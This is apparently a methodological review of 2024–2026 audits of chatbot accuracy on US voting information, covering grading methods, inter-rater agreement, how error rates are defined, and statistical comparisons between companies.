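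In Spanish, 55 percent of answers were accurate and complete, 16 points lower than in English. Incomplete answers account for about 64 percent of the drop. The rest came mostly from outdated and inaccurate answers, which rose from 12 to 18 percent. The drop was largest on a basic question, whether a person can vote by mail in a given state. Only 42 percent of the Spanish answers to that question were accurate and complete, 35 points lower than in English. Muse Spark gave a complete answer only for Arizona, and DeepSeek only for Colorado and Michigan.

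The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so length does not explain the missing details. Literal translation made some Spanish answers worse, for example by confusing polling places with county election offices. A voter who takes a ballot to the wrong place could have trouble casting it.

All these percentages describe the products as of June 2026. Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-6, Google has released Gemini 4, and Anthropic has released newer Claude models. OpenAI also added voting information from Democracy Works to ChatGPT in October. A voter who asked one of these chatbots the same question just before the election may have got a better answer. The finding about Spanish is worth retesting first, because ISD doubts that general improvements in the models will close the gap.

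### The questions most models got wrong

Each ordinary question had 12 answers, one per model in each language. On four of the 150 questions, seven to nine of the 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate. One was the question about Arizona's deadline for fixing a signature, and the other three came from Pennsylvania, Ohio and Minnesota.

The Pennsylvania question is whether officials will notify a voter who makes a mistake on a mail ballot, and whether the voter can fix it. In at least one language, every model gave the outdated answer that officials could reject a ballot solely because the date on the outer envelope was wrong or missing, which the 2025 court ruling no longer allows. This error does no harm to a voter who has yet to fill in the envelope and will now date it carefully, but someone who has already mailed an undated ballot may think the vote is lost.

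The Ohio question is whether someone who missed the deadline to change their address can still vote. Seven of the 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate. Models often sent the voter to the wrong polling place. They also overstated the consequences of casting a provisional ballot at the wrong location. Officials set provisional ballots aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. The question is hard because the right instructions depend on where the person moved from and to, which isn't specified. A chatbot could ask for those details or explain each case, but many of the models gave one answer as if it applied to everyone.

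Seven of the 12 answers to the Minnesota question, used in the worked example, were outdated or inaccurate. Models frequently repeated a witness rule that the state had dropped two years earlier.

These four questions make up less than 3 percent of the set but produced about 30 of the roughly 270 outdated or inaccurate answers. Answers with the same grade can also do very different amounts of harm. The outdated answer about Arizona can make a voter miss the deadline, while most Minnesotans who follow the outdated witness rule will still vote successfully.

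### Questions that contain a false claim

ISD asked five leading questions for each state, such as whether hackers can get into voting machines or how many noncitizens vote without getting caught. It graded the replies with nine codes instead of the voter scale, because what matters here is how the reply treats the claim. A grader first writes down the central claim and decides whether the reply rejects it, affirms it, takes no clear position or declines to answer. A reply that rejects the claim gets a better code if it also links to a reliable source and acknowledges a legitimate concern, such as wanting secure elections. A reply that affirms the claim gets a worse code if it adds a new falsehood or urges the user to act on it.

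The models rejected the claims in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones, and affirmed them in four of 300 English answers and seven of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the rest took no clear position, and these came mainly from Muse Spark and Gemini. ISD calls the result a best case because most of the claims were famous ones that journalists had already debunked, and each conversation ended after one reply.

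Some of the grades are debatable. Asked how many noncitizens vote undetected in Ohio, GPT-5.5 estimated between zero and 20 in a typical major election and cited the state's own audit. The central claim, as defined in the grading instructions, is that noncitizens vote undetected in meaningful numbers. Under those instructions, this answer counts as affirming the claim and adding a new falsehood, because nobody can count undetected votes. The estimate does have no basis, but 20 votes in a state with about eight million voters would contradict the claim.

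Five of the six models failed to reject a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Both of ISD's questions on this subject build on a real case, in which the state threw out a 2018 congressional result because mail ballots were handled illegally, so a model that accepts part of such a question may be right. Auditors can avoid this problem by separating the true and false parts of a loaded question before grading the replies.

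### A panel of officials in 2024

For an earlier audit, in January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news site Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, brought together more than 40 election officials, AI experts and journalists. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that teams of two to six people rated five models' answers to 26 questions, 130 answers in all. Each person voted yes or no on whether an answer was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased, and an answer could receive more than one label.

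Panel majorities rated 51 percent of the 130 answers inaccurate, 40 percent harmful, 38 percent incomplete and 13 percent biased. GPT-4 did best, with about a fifth of its answers inaccurate. The results are now dated, since the panel tested models such as Claude 2 and Llama 2, which it accessed through APIs. The sample was also too small to rank the weaker models reliably.

The panel's strength was its knowledge of how voting rules work in practice. When asked how to register in Nevada, four of the five models gave a cutoff weeks before the election and did not mention that voters can register on election day. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state and one of the raters, said that a person who relied on such an answer close to election day "would have never voted". An election official can see immediately that this omission could stop someone from voting, but a researcher using a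 checklist may record it only as a missing item.

The labels were less precise than the raters' knowledge. The panel defined an inaccurate answer as one with "misleading or untrue information" and an incomplete one as leaving out enough information that it could mislead, so a misleading omission fits both definitions. Raters also cited broken links and wrong phone numbers as accuracy problems, so a minor slip and a false deadline could get the same label. They spent much time on whether answers were harmful, and they split evenly most often on whether answers were biased.

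The share of answers rated inaccurate also depends on how the raters' votes are combined. It was 51 percent under the majority rule, but would have been 63 percent if one vote had been enough. The one-vote rule also becomes stricter as a team grows. Suppose each rater wrongly objects to a sound answer one time in ten. At least one of two independent raters will object 19 percent of the time, but at least one of six will object 47 percent of the time. A majority rule was therefore the better choice for teams of different sizes.

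### Forum AI's 90 percent

Forum AI, a US startup that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 questions about the news. Ninety percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story from May. Nearly 36 percent contained at least one factual error.

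An answer failed if it had a single fault. At least 54 of every 100 election answers failed even though the graders found no factual error in them. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives a partisan lean and a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as examples of other faults. An answer that gave the correct deadline but linked to China's Global Times would therefore fail. The link may be a fair reason to criticize the answer, but it wouldn't cause a voter to miss the deadline.

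The subjects were also much broader than voting, since Forum AI counts Iran, the economy and public opinion as topics relevant to voters, along with election procedures. The 36 percent figure is therefore not an error rate for voting rules and is not comparable to the 12 percent from ISD's English questions. Anchor Change, whose author discloses that she is one of Forum AI's experts, made the figure sound worse with the headline claim that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time", which most readers would take to mean factually wrong.

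Some of the factual errors are easy to check. Claude, for example, attributed two quotes about Democrats' use of social media to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to his daughter and successor, Adelita. Across all topics, 9 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained a factual error, compared with 25 percent for Gemini, 41 percent for Claude and 43 percent for Grok. OpenAI and Google also came first and second in ISD's English results. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement on this order is better evidence for it than either set of percentages alone.

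Forum AI has a commercial interest in the subject. It evaluates AI systems for a monthly fee and provides AI companies with training data, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). Its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, which competes with the four chatbots in the study. Some of its experts are paid and others own shares in the company. These interests give outsiders good reason to want to see the chatbots' answers and the grades they received, though they don't show that the grades are wrong.

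In response to the study, an Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to treat opposing viewpoints equally. The Star reports that the other three companies did not comment. Campbell Brown, Forum AI's chief executive and a former head of news partnerships at Meta, defends outside evaluation by saying that AI companies are otherwise "grading their own homework". She is right that someone else should do the grading, but a firm that hopes to sell its services to those companies is less independent of them than a university or a nonprofit without such customers.

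### Language models as graders

Forum AI used a set of AI judges to grade 12,542 answers. Experts helped define good answers, and the company then adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86 percent of the time. Forum AI calls the answers "expert-judged", although people did not read all of them.

ISD gave a language model a smaller part in grading the ordinary voter questions. The model compared each answer with the reference material and flagged possible omissions, inaccuracies and outdated facts. A team of seven analysts then assigned the grades. Using a model this way saves time because it can check a long reply against a long list in seconds. However, a person who starts from a list of flagged faults may check those and skim the rest, which makes them more likely to overlook a fault the model missed.

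A grading model can also share the chatbot's mistakes. If both learned Minnesota's old witness rule, the grader may approve an answer that repeats it. The auditor should supply the reference answer and tell the model to grade only against it. The auditor should also remove the chatbots' names, since a model may favour answers from its own family and a human grader may prefer a particular brand. The 2024 panel could see the names, and Angwin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the ratings.

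For the leading questions, ISD used a language model to assign the codes and published its instructions, so others can look for weaknesses. The chatbot's name was visible, and the grader was only instructed to ignore it. The instructions also described the mix of codes to expect and mentioned that the strongest brand had produced the clearest fabrication. Such hints can push a grader towards the expected result. Analysts reviewed 5 percent of the codes, about 30 answers, and judged the model to be between 92 and 100 percent accurate. With so few answers, one more mistake would lower the figure by about three points.

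### Measuring agreement

The usual way to test a grading scale is to have two people grade the same answers without seeing each other's work. If they often disagree, the definitions are unclear or the graders need more training. The simplest measure is the share of answers to which both gave the same grade, but some of that agreement comes from chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

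κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two graders sort 100 answers into "fully accurate" and "faulty". Each calls 71 fully accurate, and they agree on 82. By chance alone, they would both say "fully accurate" 0.71 × 0.71 = 50.4 percent of the time and both say "faulty" 0.29 × 0.29 = 8.4 percent of the time, for a total of 58.8 percent. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or about 0.56, which is only moderate agreement even though the graders agreed on 82 percent of the answers.

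Agreement on rare grades should be reported separately, because overall agreement can be high even when graders disagree completely about the grade that matters most. For example, if two graders each mark six of 100 answers as outdated but never pick the same ones, they still have 88% agreement on whether answers are outdated.

ISD had analysts independently review 300 answers and compare their assessments with the original grades, but its report gives no agreement rate. Without one, it is hard to know how consistently graders distinguished "incomplete" answers from "accurate and complete" ones, the distinction that requires the most judgement. Analysts also reread another 300 answers to the questions on which a model's English and Spanish grades differed most. Corrections to these grades would tend to shrink the language gap, because the analysts did not look as closely for gaps that the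 first grading had missed. This check is therefore unlikely to have produced the 16-point drop.

The 86 percent agreement that Forum AI reports still allows many wrong grades, especially when an answer must pass three tests. If, as a worst case, the judges wrongly failed 14 percent of sound answers on each test and these mistakes were independent, a faultless answer would pass all three only 64 percent of the time (0.86³). In reality, some of the disagreements will be judges passing answers that experts would fail. The 86 percent figure could also be too high if the company measured agreement on the same answers it used to adjust the judges. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes testing whether its experts agreed with one another before it brought in the AI judges, which is the right order because judges can hardly match a consensus that doesn't exist.

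Members of the 2024 panel discussed the answers and voted by voice or by raising their hands, so the panel did not measure how often they would have agreed independently. Even so, about 12 percent of the answers had at least one vote for "inaccurate" but no majority. Secret votes would probably have revealed more disagreement.

In a sound procedure, a language model flags possible faults, a person assigns every grade, and a second person grades a random sample without seeing the first grade or the model's notes. The sample must include answers that the model did not flag. A third person can settle disagreements, and the auditor should publish the agreement rate for each grade.

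### Whether an omission is an error

Whether to count omissions affects an audit's headline figure more than any other choice. In ISD's English results, 29 percent of answers have a fault if omissions count and 12 percent if they don't. The "nearly a third" in Nix's TIME article appears to be the 29 percent figure.

One argument for counting omissions is that a voter can check a date but has no reason to look for an option the reply never mentioned. A voter without identification who doesn't learn about provisional ballots may go home without voting. Karen Brinson Bell, then the director of North Carolina's election board, made this argument on the 2024 panel after four of five models left student cards off the list of accepted identification. Ignoring omissions would also hide most of the harm to Spanish speakers, who more often got the core of an answer without the details they needed.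 In the States United study, an audit that looked only for false statements would have given ChatGPT full marks in early 2026, even though nearly nine in ten of its lists of candidates for governor were incomplete.

Counting omissions as errors has drawbacks. The auditor decides which items are necessary, and a longer list produces a higher error rate from the same replies. Long lists like ISD's can also encourage companies to make answers longer, and Angwin and colleagues found that inaccurate answers in the 2024 panel's data were longer on average than accurate ones. A voter can fill in an incomplete answer by asking a follow-up question or opening a link, but a false deadline gives no sign that it is wrong. Finally, people who hear that 29 percent of answers had faults are likely to think that 29 percent were false.

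ISD's report is not quite consistent about how serious an incomplete answer is. By its definition, an answer is incomplete only if a voter who follows it could run into a failure, such as a rejected ballot, so the 16 percent of English answers with this grade could all lead to a lost vote. But ISD describes only a separate 12 percent as potentially able to "meaningfully mislead" voters, and it acknowledges that some of the details missing from incomplete answers were merely useful. The share of dangerous answers is probably between 12 and 29 percent, and narrowing that range would require regrading the incomplete ones.

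Whether omissions count as errors can also change how states rank. Of the ten states, Pennsylvania had the highest share of accurate and complete answers, so it ranks first if omissions count. If only outdated or inaccurate answers count, it ranks behind Georgia, which had the lowest share of those at 7 percent, compared with Pennsylvania's 16 percent.

It is better to count an omission as an error only when it could stop the person from voting or keep their vote from being counted. The BBC/EBU toolkit for news answers uses a similar test, based on whether a fault could materially mislead the user. Applied to voting, that test would fail a reply that doesn't tell someone without identification about the provisional ballot. Graders can apply it consistently if the reference answers already mark the necessary items. The results should still list omissions separately, so that readers who disagree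 with the auditor's list of necessary items can use only the rate for false and outdated statements.

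## Calculating and comparing error rates

An auditor calculates a chatbot's error rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total. The rate depends on whether the total includes replies that gave no answer, and a Washington Post test from October 2026 shows how much these can change it. A difference between two chatbots' error rates may also be due to chance.

### The Washington Post's voter guides

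The Post asked six popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Alexa+, to list all the races and candidates for addresses in every US county. It then analysed more than 3,000 of their guides (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*).

Some guides listed races that did not exist. ChatGPT included a US Senate race for an address in Missouri, which had none in 2026, and Alexa+ listed Chuck Schumer's New York seat, which was not up for election that year. Other guides put real candidates in the wrong race. For an address in Wyoming, Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and then named Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the US Senate. Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

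The Post's main figures concern congressional districts. In 48 percent of cases the guide named no district, although every voter had a House race on the ballot. Of the guides that did name one, 22 percent named the wrong one, so the voter would have read about candidates they could not vote for. The shares of all guides are:

| Result | Calculation | Share of all guides |
|---|---|---|
| No district | | 48% |
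| Right district | 52% × 78% | 41% |
| Wrong district | 52% × 22% | 11% |

The error rate is therefore 22 percent of the guides that named a district, or 11 percent of all guides. The share of all guides that failed to give the right district, for whatever reason, is 59 percent. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026), a story on the news site Futurism, has the line "A nearly 48-percent error rate" under its headline. That figure is the share of non-answers, none of which named a wrong district.

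Some auditors deliberately count non-answers as failures. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on false claims that were spreading online in June 2025. Of the 330 replies, 94 contained false information and 38 gave no answer, which NewsGuard combined into a "fail rate" of 40 percent. The false replies alone were 28 percent of all replies, or 32 percent of those that gave an answer. The combined rate is a fair measure of how often users didn't get what they needed, but a poor measure of how often chatbots misinform people, because someone who gets no answer can still look elsewhere.

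The 22 percent figure covers only district errors. A guide with the right district could still include an imaginary Senate race, so the share of guides with any error is probably higher. One guide can also contain several errors. For an address in Maryland's 4th district, AI Mode gave the 5th district and said that Representative Steny Hoyer faced a Republican challenger there, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. An auditor would record one failure here when counting guides, or two when counting statements.

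Choosing addresses by county also affects the rate. Loving County, Texas, has fewer than 100 residents but counts as much as Los Angeles County, which has nearly 10 million. Most rural counties lie wholly within one House district, so a chatbot can get the district right from the county alone. In a big county with many districts, it has to locate the exact address. Because so many voters live in these big counties, the error rate for the average voter may well be higher than 22 percent.

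### How a chatbot can look accurate by rarely answering

Claude and Alexa+ did worst in the Post's test, naming the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but Schaul and Duncan explain that this was only because they usually named no district.

Suppose an auditor gives two invented chatbots the same 100 addresses:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
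|---|---|---|
| Right district | 80 | 6 |
| Wrong district | 20 | 4 |
| No district | 0 | 90 |
| Errors as a share of all addresses | 20% | 4% |
| Errors as a share of districts named | 20% | 40% |

Chatbot B's error rate is one-fifth of A's by the first measure and twice A's by the second. The first measures how often a voter who asks will receive a wrong district. The second measures how often a district is wrong when the chatbot names one. Auditors should publish both rates and the three counts so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

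Even the two rates together can mislead if a chatbot answers only the easy questions. Six states have a single House seat, and a chatbot that named a district only in those states would never be wrong. To check for this, the auditor can compare two chatbots on only the addresses where both named a district.

A company can also lower its chatbot's error rate by making it answer fewer questions. Amazon told the Post that it had found the cause of the errors and had paused Alexa's ability to create voter guides. If the Post repeated the test during the pause, Alexa+ would give no districts, right or wrong. That would be an improvement for voters who would otherwise have received a wrong district, provided Alexa+ sends them to an official lookup tool. Auditors should therefore record how many non-answers include such a referral.

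Non-answers can also distort comparisons between languages. Gardner reports non-answer rates of 32 percent in Spanish and 14 percent in English. If the answers given were equally reliable in both languages, the error rate as a share of all replies would be about a fifth lower in Spanish. Spanish speakers would seem better served even though they got fewer answers.

The Post's article does not support a precise ranking of the six products. The United States has just over 3,100 counties, so 3,000-odd guides come to about one per county. If the Post sent each address to only one chatbot, each product received about 500 addresses, and some products may have received harder addresses than others. The Post discloses that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper and that it has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity. Its findings about Alexa+ were harsh and give no sign that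 it favoured Amazon.

### Whether a gap is more than luck

In ISD's audit, 134 of GPT-5.5's 150 English answers (89.3 percent) were accurate and complete, compared with 126 (84 percent) for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gap of 5.3 percentage points amounts to eight answers, and another 150 questions of the same kind might have produced a different gap.

A 95 percent confidence interval shows how large that uncertainty is. If auditors repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true gap. For two shares, p₁ and p₂, from n answers each, the margin on either side of the measured gap is roughly:

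margin = 1.96 × √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

GPT-5.5 scored 89.3 percent and Gemini 84 percent, a gap of 5.3 points. With a sample size of 150, the margin of error is 7.7 points, so GPT-5.5 could be anywhere from about 2 points worse than Gemini to 13 points better, and these figures alone don't show which model is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64 percent, 25 points below GPT-5.5. The interval for that gap runs from 16 to 34 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation for it.

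An audit of six models has 15 pairs to compare. Even if all six were equally good, each pair would have about a 5 percent chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. An auditor who searches all 15 pairs for a gap has a good chance of finding one that reflects only random variation, so it is better to choose the important comparisons in advance.

#### Comparing answers to the same questions

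The formula above treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, as if each model had received its own 150 questions. In fact ISD gave both models the same ones. Some questions are hard for every model, and a question that both get wrong is no help in deciding which is better. Only the questions on which one succeeds and the other fails count:

gap = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

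Here b is the number of questions that only GPT-5.5 answered fully and c is the number that only Gemini did. GPT-5.5 had 16 faulty answers and Gemini had 24, so b − c is always 8, but the margin depends on how many questions both got wrong:

| Both faulty | Only GPT-5.5 right (b) | Only Gemini right (c) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 13 | −2 to +13 points |
| 10 | 14 | 6 | −0.4 to +11 points |
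| 16 | 8 | 0 | +2 to +9 points |

If the models share three faults, about as many as chance would produce, the interval is the same as before. But suppose Gemini fails every question that GPT-5.5 fails and eight more. If the models were equally good, each of those eight disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance that all eight would favour the same model is less than 1 percent. The same two percentages can therefore be weak or strong evidence that the models differ, depending on how many faults they share. ISD makes its answers and grades available to researchers on request, so they could count the shared faults.

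#### Questions about the same state

Both formulas assume that the answers are independent. But ISD asked 15 questions about each of ten states, and answers about the same state tend to be right or wrong together. No model got more than 70 percent of its Arizona answers fully right, and Arizona was GPT-5.5's worst state. One change in the law, such as Arizona's new deadline for fixing a signature, can cause errors in several answers about voting by mail.

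Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

In this formula, m is the number of questions per state and r is the correlation between answers about the same state. With 15 questions and a modest correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.7. The 150 answers provide only as much information as 88 independent ones, and the margin of error for a model's score grows by 30 percent.

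The simplest remedy for two models is to calculate the gap between them in each state and see how much the ten gaps vary. Suppose GPT-5.5 had 2, 0, 1, 0, 3, −1, 1, 0, 2 and 0 more fully correct answers than Gemini in the ten states. These numbers are invented, but they add up to the real total of eight. A standard calculation based on their spread gives an interval from about −0.5 to +11 points. If one state had supplied all eight, the interval would be much wider, because the result would provide little information about the other nine. The states were not a random sample, so even this interval applies only to states with similarly unsettled rules.

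The spread between models also varied by state. It was only 23 points in Arizona, but 53 points in Ohio, where scores ran from 30 to 83 percent, and 60 points in North Carolina, where they ran from 27 to 87 percent. An audit of Arizona alone would have made the six models look much more alike than an audit of Ohio alone would have.

These intervals do not account for mistakes in the audit itself, such as a wrong reference answer or questions that favour one product. A larger sample narrows the intervals but does not correct these mistakes.

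### What zero errors can prove

States United found no factual errors in its second round. The first formula breaks down here, because with no errors the margin it gives is zero. The right calculation starts from the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers when the true error rate is p:

chance of no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the chance of finding no errors in n answers to 5 percent and solving for the true error rate, p, gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true error rate were above 3/n, a test of n answers would find at least one error more than 95 percent of the time. For 402 answers, this limit is 0.75 percent.

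But that total includes Google's bare lists of links, which made up all 79 replies from the election-sceptic account and many from the private sessions. The percentages that States United published fit totals of about 160 ChatGPT replies and 81 written summaries from Google. The limit rises as the lists drop out:

| Replies counted | Number | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 402 | 0.75% |
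| All except the 79 lists from the sceptical account | 323 | 0.9% |
| Only replies with written text | about 241 | 1.2% |
| ChatGPT | about 160 | 1.9% |
| Google's written summaries | about 81 | 3.7% |

These limits still treat repeated answers to one question as independent. The second round had only about 30 different questions, counting each state's version separately. A chatbot that made no errors on 30 questions could still get about 10 percent of similar questions wrong.

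### Why published rates run from 0 to 90 percent

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is also useful for comparing companies. It tested six models with 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories published the same day, in six languages and with web search on. The table lists its results beside those of the main audits of 2025 and 2026.

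| Audit | Date of answers | Products | Questions | What counts as an error | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC and EBU | May to June 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | 30 news questions | Any significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| NewsGuard | June 2025 | 11 chatbots | False claims in the news | False information or a non-answer | 40% |
| States United, first round | September to October 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Registration and election dates in six states | A false factual claim | 8.2% (ChatGPT), 6.9% (Google) |
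| States United, second round | January to February 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Voting and candidates in three states | A false factual claim | 0% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Six models from four companies | Same-day news, multiple choice | The wrong option | 4% to 31%, by model |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Elections and related news | A fault in accuracy, neutrality or sources | 90% |
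| ISD | June 2026 | Six models | Voting rules in ten states, in English | An outdated, inaccurate or incomplete answer | 29% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Seven products | Voting questions from a study of close races | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| The Washington Post | Published October 2026 | Six chatbots | Voter guides for addresses in every county | A wrong district, among guides that named one | 22% |

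Much of the range in error rates comes from how an error is defined. Forum AI's 90 percent drops to 36 percent if only factual errors count, the broadcasters' 45 percent drops to 20 percent if only serious accuracy problems count, and ISD's 29 percent drops to 12 percent without the incomplete answers. In each case, the broader definition more than doubles the rate for the same answers. States United's zero also depends on its definition, which doesn't count the incomplete lists of candidates as errors.

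Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If each statement has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 20 statements will contain at least one error 33 percent of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). This probably explains part of the difference between the error rates found by Forum AI, which asked broad questions about politics, and States United, which asked for dates and procedures.

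The overall error rate also depends on the mix of questions. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, Forum AI found factual errors in 26 percent of answers to "evergreen" questions and 44 percent of answers about breaking news. The overall rate was about 30 percent, but it would have been 35 percent if the questions had been split evenly between the two types.

The form of the question can have an even larger effect. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, average scores fell by 16 to 17 percent. When they added a false detail to the questions, models that had scored 88 to 96 percent dropped to between 19 and 70 percent. Voters who misremember a detail ask questions like these. NewsGuard built its whole test from false claims, so its 40 percent rate is not comparable to a rate for ordinary questions.

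Rates of false or outdated statements about how to vote vary much less. They were 7 to 8 percent in States United's first round and zero in its second, compared with 12 percent in ISD's English answers and 13.9 percent in the October sample. Some of the remaining difference comes from the choice of states and questions.

### Which differences between companies hold up

Error rates from different audits can't be compared directly, but the products' rankings within each audit can. The table extends the earlier comparison of ISD and Forum AI to four audits.

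| Company's model or chatbot | ISD: faulty answers in English | Innovating for the Public Good: wrong or outdated voting answers | Forum AI: answers with a factual error, all topics | Suzgun and colleagues: wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 10% | 9% | 15% (GPT-5) |
| Google (Gemini) | 16% | About 7%, as one of a group of four | 25% | 4% to 6% |
| Anthropic | 36% | 33% | 41% | 10% |
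| xAI | 34% | Not tested | 43% | 5% |

The 7 percent is the earlier estimate for four products together, so Gemini's own rate could be higher or lower.

Gemini made fewer errors than Claude in the three audits that give separate figures for both, and the fourth audit is consistent with that order. This is the best-supported difference in the table. In ISD's audit the gap is 20 percentage points, with an interval from about 10 to 30 if the answers are independent.

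ChatGPT also did much better than Claude in the three audits that graded written answers. The Post's test adds little to this comparison because ChatGPT rarely named a district. In the multiple-choice study, however, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 5 points higher than GPT-5. With 2,100 questions, the interval for that gap is roughly 3 to 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The study used older models than ISD did, and its questions were about news, not voting. Suzgun and colleagues point out that it also favoured models whose companies have better access to the BBC's pages. ChatGPT's lead over Claude is therefore well supported for written answers about voting in mid-2026, but not for every kind of question or for later models.

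The audits don't show whether ChatGPT or Gemini is more accurate. Forum AI found a large lead for ChatGPT, the gap ISD found could be due to chance, and Gemini was clearly ahead on the multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote those questions, which may have given it a small advantage. That could explain its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4, which is within the margin of error anyway, but little of its nearly 11-point lead over GPT-5.

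Grok's position changes most from one audit to another. It came second among the six models on multiple-choice questions about the day's news, but about a third of its answers to ISD's questions were faulty, and The Star reports that nearly 52 percent of its election answers in Forum AI's study contained a factual error. A high score on multiple-choice news questions is evidently a poor guide to how well a model explains voting rules. Copilot and Alexa+ appear in too few of the 2026 audits to compare their results in the same way.

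## Tracing errors to their causes

A wrong registration deadline can come from an old web page, a skipped search or a summary that left out a condition, and each cause needs a different remedy. Correcting an official page can help only if the chatbot opens it, and making the chatbot search more often won't help if it already searched and found the wrong page. Auditors can't inspect the inner workings of a commercial chatbot, but they can change one thing about a question at a time and see whether the answer changes.

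### Five checks on a wrong answer

A chatbot might tell an Arizona voter that they have five business days to fix a mismatched signature, when the rule for 2026 was five calendar days. Before looking for a cause, the auditor checks the reference answer again and repeats the original question about ten times in new chats. Because replies vary from run to run, one correct reply to a reworded question is weak evidence that the wording caused the error. Ten correct replies in a row are stronger evidence, since a chatbot that is wrong half the time would get all ten right only about once in a thousand sets of ten.

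The auditor then works through five checks, with about ten runs for each one that involves asking again:

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| See whether the chatbot searched | It did not | It relied on outdated or incomplete training data |
| Open the pages it cited | They contain the same error | An outdated or mistaken source |
| | They give the correct answer | It did not read the page, or its learned knowledge prevailed |
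| Ask again with today's date stated | The answer becomes correct | It could supply the current fact but answered for an earlier time |
| Ask again with the official page supplied | The answer becomes correct | The search missed the page, or the chatbot did not open it |
| | The answer stays wrong | It cannot apply the page correctly, or the page is unclear |
| Ask the narrow question alone | The answer becomes correct | It could supply the fact but left it out of a broader answer |

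If the page cited in the Arizona case is the permanent state code, the chatbot repeated an official source accurately but missed the temporary law that overrides it. To test whether the chatbot can apply that law, House Bill 2785, the auditor should paste in its text rather than a link, which the chatbot might not open.

Two of the checks can mislead because they also change what the chatbot searches for. Adding a date or asking about one narrow rule produces a more precise search query and may bring up a better page. Repeating these two checks with search turned off, where the product allows it, shows whether the model had learned the fact or only found it by searching. A wrong answer can also have several causes, so a correct reply after one change doesn't rule out the others.

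### When the right page is among the results

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested how well models use search results. Its questions covered 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the models tested. The facts included athletes' clubs, company officers, quarterly revenue and drug labels, but no voting rules. Every question stated the date.

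The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, with its own web search. Luna searched every time, but in 53.6 percent of cases it opened no page and answered from snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows with each link. One question gave the date as August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once and opened none of the 18 results. It answered yes, citing PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

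Next, the researchers gave Luna and five open models the same ten search results for each fact, always including a page with the correct answer. Outdated answers were much more common when a model opened no page:

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 87 of 1,366 | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 17 of 990 | 1.7% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 8 of 632 | 1.3% |

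Part of this gap may reflect differences between the models, because Qwen3-8B, the smallest and least accurate of the six, also read the least, opening no page in 76 percent of its searches. A second comparison avoids this problem by changing only how each model gets the page. Three models checked claims that placed 50 athletes at their former clubs, though all had moved in 2026. When the models had to find the right page among the search results, Gemma 4 31B accepted the old club 14 times out of 50, gpt-oss-20b 11 out of 47 and Qwen3-8B 16 out of 49. With the athlete's Wikipedia page already in the prompt, the counts fell to 0 of 50, 1 of 50 and 8 of 49. Gemma and gpt-oss-20b therefore erred mainly because they did not get to the evidence, while Qwen3-8B often erred even when the evidence was in its prompt.

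The experiment also shows why it is worth opening the cited pages. When models asked for sources gave outdated answers, 27 of their 33 citations led to pages that contradicted the answers. For current answers, 6 of 694 citations did. An auditor who assumed that an outdated answer came from an outdated source would have been wrong in most of these cases.

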